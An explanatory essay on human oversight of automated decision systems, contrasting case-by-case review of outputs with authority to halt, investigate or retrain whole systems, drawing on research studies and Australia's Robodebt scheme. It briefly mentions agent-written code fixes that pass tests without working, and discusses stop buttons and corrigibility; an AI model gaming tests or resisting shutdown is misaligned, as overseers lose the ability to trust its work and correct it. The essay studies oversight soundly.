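# Reviewing AI decisions one by one versus holding the power to halt or retrain the system

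## What separates reviewing an AI system's decisions from having authority over the system?

Human oversight of an automated system means supervising the system and having some power to influence what it does. Governments, hospitals, banks and employers use automated systems to make or recommend decisions about individuals, and some laws now require a human overseer for the riskier uses. The two main forms of oversight are checking a system's outputs one at a time and holding power over the system itself. They are easy to confuse because both are called "human oversight".

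Suppose an agency pays housing support. Each night its software compares claimants' reported income with wage records from the tax office and drafts a letter demanding repayment wherever the figures disagree. Twelve officers each read about fifty drafts a day and send, change or cancel them. One morning an officer reads a letter demanding 3,100 euros from a woman named Ana Ruiz because the records show wages from a warehouse in a city where she has never lived. The officer guesses that the software has confused two people and cancels the letter. That night the software drafts more letters with the same fault, and other officers, who don't know about Ruiz's case, send some of them.

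Three weeks later the head of the agency sees that complaints about unknown employers have tripled. She doesn't know the cause, or which letters are wrong. She suspends all the letters, correct ones included, and asks her staff to find the fault. They find that the software matches people by name and date of birth, and they need another month to make it match by tax number instead.

The officer did case-by-case review, in which a person checks a single output of a system and may accept, change or reject it. Her cancellation was an override, which leaves the system unchanged. The agency head used system-level authority, the power of a person or institution to suspend, investigate, modify or withdraw a whole system.

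| | Case-by-case review | System-level authority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it acts on | One output, such as the Ruiz letter | The process that produces the outputs |
| Evidence | The file on one case | Patterns across cases: complaints, appeals, overrides, audits |
| Time available | Often seconds or minutes per case | Usually days to months, though an emergency stop may take seconds |
| Who holds the power | Front-line staff | Senior managers, developers, regulators, ministers, courts |
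| What changes afterwards | The outcome of one case | Later outputs, until somebody reverses the change |

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), a taxonomy of the ways people take part in running AI systems, makes nearly the same distinction, separating influence on an individual decision from influence on the decision process. For instance, a weekly audit that leads to retraining can affect later decisions but comes too late for the ones the auditors examined.

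Reviewers can face severe time pressure. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many still tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

The evidence matters at least as much as the time, because the officer and the agency head each lack information the other has. The officer can't tell from one file whether an error is a stray clerical slip or a fault in the matching rule, and the agency head can't tell from a count of complaints that Ruiz is one of the victims. If somebody collected the overrides, they would give the agency head an error signal, which is any information that reaches those in charge and shows a system to be wrong.

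Often nobody connects reviewers' feedback to the system's behaviour. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Each week, the tutors gave feedback on at least five of an AI learning assistant's conversations with the course's 159 students. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before it changed what students saw, so it went into the assistant only once. Partway through, the researchers redesigned the tutors' interface, which made the work more stimulating and less solitary, but the tutors still couldn't tell whether their corrections mattered. The researchers concluded that interface design can't make up for a missing link between an overseer's intervention and the system's behaviour. A study of eight tutors on one course can't establish how common this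 problem is, but it shows that people can diligently review cases for months with almost no effect on the system.

### Halting, investigating and modifying

System-level authority consists of three powers, and different people may hold them.

Halting a system means stopping it, or one of its functions, for all cases, either temporarily or permanently. The agency head needed the authority to give the order, a mechanism that put it into effect, and some plan for the work previously done through the letters. The jump in complaints was reason enough to give the order without a diagnosis.

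This is easier when the halt does little harm. Suspending repayment letters delays money the agency is owed. If she had suspended the software that pays the housing support, tenants would have missed their rent, and she would have wanted to know much more before acting. A narrower halt also takes more knowledge. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a seminar of oversight researchers, gives the example of a hospital's clinical lead who suspends a diagnostic AI tool only for the affected medical indications. The clinical lead must already know which indications those are.

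To investigate, people need records of what the system received and produced, the skill to read them, and the supplier's cooperation if the agency bought the software. They don't need the power to stop anything, so an auditor can investigate a system without being able to change it. Investigation without that power is weak on its own. According to 2021 work by Metcalf and colleagues, cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026), an organisation's ethics team can only advise if it lacks the authority to stop a product, and organisations cut their advisory teams first.

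Modifying a system means changing its rules, data or learned parameters so that its later outputs differ. Retraining is one way to do this, in which engineers train a model again on new or corrected data. Modification is hard to do without first diagnosing the fault. In the housing agency, a programmer could replace one matching rule. If the agency had instead trained a model on past matches, engineers would have to retrain it, and if those matches contained the same mistaken identities, the new model would learn them again. Gaube and colleagues list changes to the model, full retraining, changes to the flow of data and added human checks as possible interventions, and note that choosing well among them requires tracing how the system was put together across its data sources and suppliers. Somebody also has to test whether the change worked.

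The order in which an agency uses the three powers matters. It can halt the system first, on little evidence, which gives the agency time to use the other two. But an agency that can only halt the system soon faces a poor choice between leaving it off and restarting it with the fault still there.

### Layers and loops

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they cause harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. In systemic oversight, people watch how the system performs over many tasks and then recalibrate, redesign or retrain it, as when a designer notices that a model's behaviour is drifting. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. For example, a hospital's compliance officer might order retraining on the basis of patient reports.

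Real-time oversight is almost entirely case-by-case review. The systemic and compliance layers both belong to system-level authority. The systemic layer includes most of the investigating and modifying, and the compliance layer includes the power to compel others. Oddly, none of the three definitions mentions suspending a whole system, although the clinical lead in the hospital example suspends a whole function of one. Under the framework, a real-time overseer also flags risks she can't deal with herself to the developers, but nobody at the housing agency flagged the Ruiz letter.

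Much of the literature instead describes people as in, on or over the loop. Darapaneni and colleagues give the usual definitions, in which a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors the system and intervenes on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. People in the loop start approving decisions without checking them when the volume rises, people on the loop lose vigilance, and people over the loop notice harm to individuals late.

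The housing officer is in the loop and the agency head is over it, so those two terms match the two levels fairly well. "On the loop" doesn't match a single level, because it covers two very different amounts of power. Baum and Laux compare a person in the loop to a gate, because no decision takes effect until she acts, and a person on the loop to a switch, because the process runs without her but she can redirect it. Their definition of the switch includes both someone who vetoes a single output and someone who changes the process itself.

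Researchers also disagree about which position suits which level of risk. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) reserves "in the loop" for high and medium risk and "on the loop" for low risk, and adds "human-in-command" for ultimate authority over the system. Baum and Laux argue nearly the reverse. They read the EU's AI Act, which demands effective oversight of high-risk systems, as requiring people on the loop, because someone who must click "approve" on every decision is a component of the process. In the tutor study, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues adopt this view and write that a gate which people pass as routine "supplies no oversight at all". That seems right about approval without judgement, but it would be wrong about the officer who caught the Ruiz letter. Baum and Laux do allow one person to be both a gate and an overseer.

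In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object altogether to the phrase "human in the loop". They argue that it suggests safety while obscuring what the human does and achieves, much as greenwashing obscures a company's environmental record. It is clearer to say whether a person can act on one output or on the process that produces all of them.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

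Formal power is not enough for effective oversight, whether of individual decisions or of the whole system. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk. They identify four conditions a person must meet to reduce it, and count an overseer as effective if and only if she meets all four.

The first is causal power, the ability to establish "a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world". An officer lacks it if she cancels a letter and the software issues it again the following month. An agency head lacks it if only the supplier can switch the software off and the contract gives her no right to demand that. Sterz and colleagues call actions that only seem to influence a system "pseudo-options", and give a broken stop button as one example.

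Epistemic access means "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation", including knowledge of which action would help. The officer lacks this knowledge if her screen shows the letter without the wage records behind it. Automation bias, the tendency to check a machine's output less than the evidence calls for, also limits what she knows, because she stops looking for information she could have found. When the agency head lacks this knowledge, the usual cause is a report that counts money recovered but leaves out wrong letters.

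An overseer has self-control if she can decide on any course of action open to her and follow through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. An officer on her fiftieth letter of the day is in a similar position. The condition is harder to apply to an agency head, who is alert but may decide on Monday to suspend the letters and give way on Wednesday under pressure from a minister. Whether she lost self-control or causal power depends on whether she could have held out.

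The last condition is "intentions that are fitting for their role". Someone can be able, informed and alert and still not want to do the job. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after every override may stop overriding. The agency's leaders might be reluctant to intervene because their budget already includes the repayments.

On this account, oversight can be more or less effective, and how much power or knowledge is "sufficient" depends on the setting. The overseer of a factory robot that works beside a person may need a stop button. For software that ranks university applicants, the power to disregard a ranking and report problems to the supplier might be enough.

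Sterz and colleagues wrote the conditions with an individual overseer in mind, though they think their account of responsibility can extend to groups. In an institution, oversight can also fail because knowledge and power belong to different people. An analyst at the housing agency may know about the matching fault while the head has the power to stop the letters. If the analyst's memo never reaches the head, the agency has no effective overseer, even though its staff together have everything that effective oversight requires.

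### What a stop button stops

Discussions of AI control often come down to a stop button, which could mean the power to block one decision or to halt the whole system. The difference hardly matters on a factory floor, where one machine threatens one worker and stopping the machine prevents the injury. It matters for software that handles thousands of cases, because a button on the housing officer's screen might stop the Ruiz letter, that day's batch, or every letter the agency sends.

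Article 14 of the EU AI Act, in the version that Sterz and colleagues quote, requires that overseers be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output in a particular situation. The next item on the list requires that the same overseers be able to interrupt the system through a "stop" button or similar procedure, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state. Because the two abilities are listed together and assigned to the same people, a reader could easily confuse the power to reject an output with the power to switch off the system. The word "halt" can cause the same confusion, because Gaube and colleagues use it for stopping single outputs.

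*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a scoring scheme for countries' AI rules, treats overriding decisions and deactivating systems as two separate mechanisms. On its five-step scale, rules that define either one for some critical scenarios can reach the middle step, while the top two steps require clear mechanisms for both. How much control a stop button gives depends on what it stops and for whom, who may press it, and who decides when the system starts again.

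All of this assumes that the system stops when someone orders it to. An AI system is corrigible if it does not resist when the people responsible for it correct, modify or shut it down. Corrigibility is a property of the system, separate from the system-level authority that people and institutions hold, so a perfectly corrigible system may run for years under an agency that never uses its power to stop it.

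Researchers have repeatedly found that people who review single outputs miss errors, and some observers conclude that human control over AI is worth little. That conclusion applies to the power to halt, investigate and modify a system only if this power fails for the same reasons, or for others just as common. There is some reason to worry that it does, since both kinds of control failed in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients.

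## How well do people catch errors when they review one decision at a time?

On average, reviewers are poor at catching automated systems' errors, but their performance varies a lot with what they know about the case. Researchers have studied this for decades, first in settings such as aircraft cockpits and more recently with risk scores and generative AI. Laws on automated decisions often rely on case-by-case review, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) wrote that people increasingly see human involvement as a necessary safeguard against failures such as bias and misclassification.

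### What policies ask of reviewers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in government. They include 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare.

Twenty of the documents, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The best-known example is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to such decisions if they have legal or similarly serious effects on them. More than half of the twenty also let the affected person ask for a human to review the decision afterwards.

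Another fourteen documents require that a human keep discretion over the decision. The Wisconsin Supreme Court took the same approach in *State v. Loomis* (2016), allowing judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they decided for themselves how much weight to give it.

The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input, because their drafters saw that a person can sign off on decisions without thinking about them. None defines the word precisely, but Green infers from them that a meaningful reviewer has the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information herself.

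Green's first conclusion is that people can't reliably do what these policies ask. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding someone who clicks "approve". Reviewers already have discretion in most high-stakes settings, and the evidence suggests they tend to use it badly. Giving reviewers explanations or telling them to check everything hasn't reliably helped.

The second conclusion is that the policies legitimise faulty systems. A rule that requires review makes a system look safe enough to use even if review doesn't remove the errors, and it shifts the blame for mistakes onto the reviewer. In Green's example, Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the vendors also blamed the officers. Yet the chief and the vendors were responsible for the system's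 use, and the chief had said that it was wrong 96% of the time.

The first conclusion depends on experiments and field studies, which can be checked against newer ones. The second is mainly an argument about political incentives, illustrated with cases. Green thinks part of it would hold even if review worked, since leaders could still blame the reviewer when something went wrong. He limits his claims to the judgements people make when an algorithm produces a particular output.

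Green also points out that some official guidance treats nearly constant agreement between reviewer and algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated, so agencies need regular overrides to show that the review is genuine. Green argues that an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs that many overrides.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias, the mechanism that researchers have studied most, produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, the reviewer does nothing because the system raised no alarm. An officer at the housing agency would make this error if she missed a family receiving too little support because the software did not flag it. In a commission error, the reviewer follows a wrong output despite evidence against it. An officer made this error if he sent the letter to Ana Ruiz even though the file contained proof that she had never worked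 in that city.

Experts are susceptible to automation bias as well as novices. In the research Green reviews, training reduces some aspects of it but doesn't eliminate it, and it persists even when people are explicitly told to verify the system's output. Complex tasks and time pressure can make it worse. The tutors and psychologists who had about 15 seconds for each exam answer would have struggled to check the grading properly even with perfect discipline.

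The problem gets harder to fix over time as reviewers lose skill. Green draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation". An organisation typically automates a task because the machine does it better than the staff, at least in some respects, and then asks the same staff to judge the machine. Judging a prediction is harder than making one, and the staff now get less practice at the underlying task.

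Reviewers often don't know the reasons for an output either. A reviewer who sees only a score of 17 out of 20 can check the conclusion but not the reasoning behind it. In several experiments that Green cites, explanations didn't help people use algorithmic predictions. In some, they made people trust wrong recommendations more, and in one the explanations had no basis in how the algorithm worked.

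Reviewers can also do harm by intervening. They may reject a system's advice after seeing it make mistakes, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. Judges in several American jurisdictions have often overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates, and some judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. A high override rate is therefore weak evidence that review is working, because reviewers may be overriding the wrong cases. In London, by contrast, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct at three times the actual rate.

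A system's output can influence reviewers even when they don't simply accept it. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) examined whether a risk score makes people care more about reducing risk at the expense of other values. Green cites this study and other experiments on judges, law students and laypeople as evidence that it does, often without the decision-makers noticing. A judge might disagree with the score and still give less weight to the defendant's liberty than she would have without it.

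### Two experiments on risk scores and discrimination

In an earlier experiment, Green and Chen (*Disparate Interactions*, 2019) tested whether people could improve on a risk score. They first trained a model on American court records to predict whether a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or fail to appear in court. The model was about as accurate as the tools courts used at the time. Given one defendant who violated the terms of release and one who didn't, it ranked the violator as riskier only about 67% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%.

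The researchers then recruited 554 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person read profiles of 25 defendants and estimated each defendant's risk, for a total of 13,850 predictions. Participants in the control condition saw only the profiles, while the others also saw the model's predictions. Everyone could earn a bonus for accuracy, based on one minus the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. If a defendant caused no trouble, an estimate of 0% earned the full reward and 50% earned three-quarters of it.

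Participants who saw the model's predictions still did worse than the model. The more confident people were in their own performance, the worse they tended to perform, and their ratings of the model's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy.

To measure how much the score affected people, Green and Chen compared the average estimates of the two groups:

influence = (estimate with the score − estimate without it) ÷ (score − estimate without it)

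People who saw a defendant's risk score added a bias of their own. The score's influence was measured by how far it moved people's estimates towards it, as a fraction of the gap between the score and the estimates of people who hadn't seen it. If people without the score put the risk at 30%, the score was 50%, and people who saw it said 40%, the influence was 0.5. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, it had 25.9% more influence for Black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to estimate a higher risk than the score when the defendant was Black.

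The participants were laypeople, and Green and Chen say that judges might behave differently. For a later experiment from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024).

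The researchers had previously paid 528 members of the public to add up numbers and to play a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. This gave them real outcomes to predict. They trained "generic" models that used an applicant's gender and nationality, among other facts, and "fair" models that left those two out. The professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs of applicants. Of the professionals, 477 had advice from a generic model, 474 had it from a fair one, and 460 decided alone. The researchers warned the people using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

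The warning achieved little. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice, and their oversight didn't prevent discrimination by the generic model. Those with the fair model showed less gender bias but no less nationality bias.

The EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission's own policy research group, reported from the same study that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", which suggests that they weren't obeying it blindly. The group later stressed (EU Policy Lab, 2025) that overseers were just as likely to follow a system whether or not its designers had programmed it for fairness. These findings can both be true if people gave advice from both kinds of system the same, fairly low weight. If so, the professionals' own preferences were much of the problem. Before choosing, 60% had said they preferred German applicants and 51% had said they preferred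 men.

The professionals also had a financial incentive to pick applicants who performed well, but none to choose fairly. In interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. Many of them may therefore have lacked the intentions that Sterz and colleagues consider fitting for an overseer, so we can't infer from the experiment how well a reviewer would do if her job were to find discrimination.

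Both experiments also gave the reviewers almost no information that the model lacked. Green and Chen's participants saw the five facts that the model used, plus race and gender. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately limited their models to facts that the professionals could also see. A reviewer in this position has to predict better than the model from nearly the same data. The officer who cancelled the Ruiz letter had an easier task, because something in the file contradicted the output.

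### What the meta-analyses add

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so its results depend less on the design of any one experiment. The experiments yielded 370 comparisons between a person alone, an AI system alone, and the two together.

Hedges' g expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By this measure, people with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but the combination did worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger (g = −0.27) when people chose among fixed options, the kind of task most like approving or rejecting a decision.

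The average combines two opposite results. When people alone did better than the AI system alone, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI system alone did better, adding a person made the results worse than the system's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that varied the task but kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same.

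| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI | Net change in correct answers per 100, compared with AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | −4 |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | +17 |

The AI system got 27 in 100 answers wrong in both tasks. In the bird task, people must have corrected at least 17 of those 27 errors, and more if they also introduced new ones. In the hotel review task, they introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement over the AI's.

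This is awkward for case-by-case review, because an organisation that automates a task to get more accurate decisions will usually choose a system that is more accurate than its staff. Review should help more where an organisation has automated to save money, using a system that is less accurate than its staff. But that organisation may not want to pay for enough staff time to do the review.

The experiments in the 2024 analysis mostly predate widespread use of generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative systems, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The intervals of the two analyses overlap, so the figures don't establish that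 the loss has grown.

There are reasons to be cautious about the new figures. Only 171 of the comparisons included the AI system working alone, so the negative result depends on a small part of the data. AI agents also searched for and screened the papers and extracted the data. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability. The analysis includes creative work as well as decisions, so it tests review less directly than the 2024 analysis.

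Still, it gives some hints about what might work. People and AI systems did better together when they handled different parts of a task. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, although the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect. Online crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants, so experiments like Green and Chen's may underestimate how much trained staff benefit. These are correlations across very different studies, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat them as hypotheses to test in new experiments.

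Reviewers may still catch errors even when the average is negative. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding standards for effective oversight: taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and performing better together than either the person or the system could alone. The meta-analyses show that the average combination of person and system fails the third. Average accuracy can also be a poor measure of a reviewer's usefulness. Suppose a housing officer wrongly cancels five correct letters, each easy to reissue, and stops one mistaken demand that would have led to an eviction. She has made the agency less accurate but may well have done more good than harm.

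For some decisions, there is no agreed correct answer against which to count errors. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, makes this point about discrimination in hiring. EU law has relied less on statistical tests of discrimination than on context and judges' intuition. Without a known right outcome, it is hard to show that a reviewer relied too much on the machine.

### When review worked

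The best evidence in favour of case-by-case review comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that condenses hundreds of pieces of administrative data into a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool labels the highest-risk cases "mandatory", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate them.

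Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the model received incorrect facts about some families and displayed the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out the correct scores and compared them with what the workers did. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, including some from before the tool was in use.

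The workers paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it was introduced, but their investigation rate for cases that qualified for the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%.

Workers also noticed many cases where the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. They seem to have had good reasons, since more than half of the investigated families with understated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

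The evidence on overstated scores is weaker. Workers investigated 66% of all cases that carried the mandatory label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. So they were more likely to decline an investigation when the label was wrong, even though declining required a supervisor's approval. They still investigated most of the wrongly labelled families. The score was only one consideration, so other facts may have justified some of those investigations.

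De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't vary the working conditions, but they identify several that probably helped. The workers heard the call itself and had time to look up the original administrative records, which were correct even when the tool's copy was not. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the raw data. The researchers ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. If not, the quality of review could decline as experienced workers leave, even if the tool stays the same.

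The first condition seems to me the most important in explaining why the results differ from the experiments on risk scores.

Unlike Green and Chen's participants and the European professionals, the Allegheny workers had separate and better evidence about the facts that the tool had wrong. The "correct" score in the Allegheny study is the one the model would have given with the right inputs, so the study shows that workers could compensate for corrupted data. It doesn't show that they could detect a bias in the model itself, which the original records might share. Green acknowledges the Allegheny result but also cites a 2020 study in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgements worse.

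Green reports that reviewers can also do better when they have to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. This keeps them practising the task and gives them their own judgement to compare with the output, but it loses much of the time automation was supposed to save.

The Allegheny workers did well with individual families, but they apparently didn't identify the fault behind the wrong scores, and their overrides left the faulty queries in place. The tool displayed a score without its inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that workers might have discovered the problem if they had seen the inputs, but that displaying them might also have discouraged workers from checking the original records.

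### Approving the work of AI agents

Newer AI systems make review harder because they act as well as advise. A software agent plans a programming task, edits files and runs commands, so the person responsible has to judge both a long series of actions and the final code. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used such agents at work, most of them at least several times a week.

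The developers oversaw their agents by setting limits and configuring the agent before giving it a task, working out a plan with it, watching it run, and reviewing the result. They found agent-written code difficult to review, and some took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. That is risky, because other research has found agent-written fixes that pass the tests and still don't work. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the developers' approach as "efficient, not perfect, oversight".

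The shortcut resembles automation bias, except that the developer defers to an automated test instead of the agent. It may still be a sensible use of limited time if the tests are good. Interviews can't show whether it is, because they don't measure how many bad actions the developers approved. The sample of 17 was also small and unusually favourable to good oversight. Most were experienced programmers in well-resourced organisations, and 12 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced users to have more trouble.

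Developers use two of the four methods before the agent has produced anything to approve. A developer who forbids an agent to delete files limits what it can do in every later step, and doesn't have to catch each deletion as it happens. This gives developers a little of the power over the process that most reviewers lack.

### What the reviewers could change

Most of the other people in these studies could change only the output in front of them. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, and the experiments measured how good those decisions were. Green and Chen's participants could enter a different risk estimate but couldn't correct the model. The Allegheny workers could disregard a score but had no control over the faulty queries. None of these studies measured whether someone who saw many errors together would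 recognise a common cause, or would halt the system if given the authority.

The Joint Research Centre's experiment comes closest to comparing review of individual decisions with control of the whole system. The researchers told the professionals who used the generic model that it took account of gender and nationality. The professionals could respond only by choosing differently in one pair of applicants at a time, and they didn't prevent the discrimination. The researchers, who controlled the models, could remove gender and nationality from the inputs, which reduced the gender bias in the professionals' choices. The nationality bias remained, because the professionals could still override this fair model to suit their own preferences.

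## How did Robodebt fail at both levels?

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 and demanded repayment from people who had supposedly received too much in social security benefits. It used a faulty method to work out what people had earned. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts 794,000 debts, none with a legal basis, against 526,000 people.

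The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, later obtained the government's internal legal advice and heard 115 witnesses. The overview of its final report, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, describes the scheme's history in two departments. Human Services paid the benefits and ran the scheme, while Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law behind it.

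### Income averaging

Australian law bases a person's benefit on what she earns in each fortnight, so that she gets support when she has little income. The tax office didn't hold fortnightly figures, only the total each employer had paid her over some period, which the employer could report as the whole financial year. Averaging estimates her fortnightly income by dividing that total equally among the fortnights in the period.

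Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and earns nothing for the next 13 while on benefits. She reports this correctly. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her A$26,000 that year, and averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights.

Under a simplified version of the real income tests, she can earn A$150 a fortnight without penalty and loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that.

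| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Correct cut in benefit per fortnight | None, as she claims nothing | A$0 |
| Cut in benefit after averaging | None, as she claims nothing | A$425 |

cut per fortnight = (A$1,000 − A$150) × 0.5 = A$425

false debt = A$425 × 13 = A$5,525

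She owes nothing, but the calculation gives a debt of A$5,525. Robodebt could also add a 10% penalty of A$552.50, officially called a "recovery fee".

The A$26,000 is correct, so comparing it with the employer's annual total wouldn't reveal the mistake. If the employer had given her exact dates of work, averaging would have been harmless, because A$26,000 spread over the 13 working fortnights is A$2,000 in each. Averaging can also err in the other direction. Someone who is on benefits all year and alternates between earning A$300 and nothing should lose A$75 in each working fortnight under the simplified test, but based on her average of A$150, she would lose nothing.

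Some of the people the government pursued did owe money. But averaging their income couldn't show which people had been overpaid, or by how much, unless they had earned about the same every fortnight.

### From officers to software and back

Human Services had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. Each year it gave compliance officers about 20,000 files, those with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't explain the mismatch, required the employer to supply detailed pay information. Officers sometimes used averaging, often after the person had agreed that it matched their real income.

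Under Robodebt, the department could raise a debt from tax data that neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed. The Royal Commission's overview treats this as the major difference from the old process. The scheme also went back about five years and proposed 866,857 reviews for the first three financial years.

The guidance page *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, from Services Australia (the successor to Human Services), lists four versions of the scheme: a manual process, the Online Compliance Intervention, Employment Income Confirmation, and Check and Update Past Income.

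In the manual stage of 2015, staff still handled the cases, but they relied on the tax data when a person didn't respond. Only about 40% of people made contact during the pilots. An officer who followed this rule would have calculated the same A$5,525 for the woman in the example as the software did later.

The online stage began with a limited release in July 2016 and a full one that September. After a trial with around 1,000 people, Human Services began sending 20,000 notices a week, as many cases as its officers had previously reviewed in a year. To save staff time, it left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters.

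If people didn't reply, or didn't send details that the system accepted, the software averaged their income. It also averaged the income of people who agreed with the tax data. The woman in the example could have logged in, seen her employer's name and the correct total of A$26,000, and clicked to confirm it. Nobody would have warned her that her answer would be used to create a debt. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts from averaged income against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online process, according to its own figures.

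The online system worked so badly that Human Services had to bring in many temporary staff to deal with enquiries, but they didn't end averaging. When the government finally stopped relying on averaging alone, The Conversation's *Department of Human Services* reported that compliance staff would now have to seek "additional proof" of a debt. So people working on the cases had been using the same method as the software.

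This makes it hard to blame Robodebt on a missing reviewer. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* reports that Holmes called the removal of human intervention "a key factor". But Carney thinks it is a stretch to call Robodebt automated decision-making, since it did little more than take the investigators out of an existing process. Automation explains the number of false debts better than it explains why they were false. Returning staff to the process could have fixed the fault only if they had resumed collecting pay records from employers.

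### What happened to individual debts

The Royal Commission found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during the online stage, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023). In practice, the person who received the letter had to check the calculation.

A person facing a Robodebt claim was badly placed to disprove it. She might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. Her employer might have closed. Some letters went to addresses that people had left years before, and the debt notices didn't explain the calculation. Lawyer Joel Townsend, who has written about legal aid and Robodebt, told the legal magazine LSJ that many disadvantaged people would be unable to disprove such a claim.

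People who disputed a debt first had to ask the department to review it. The original decision-maker reconsidered the case, then an internal review officer examined it. Some of these human reviewers also accepted averaging. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews in 2017, told the Royal Commission that averaging could produce inaccurate figures. According to the Goulburn Post, she also described a view within the department that staff could rely on tax data if they couldn't contact an employer. Nobody knows how many people gave up after an internal review, because the department didn't label Robodebt cases in its records.

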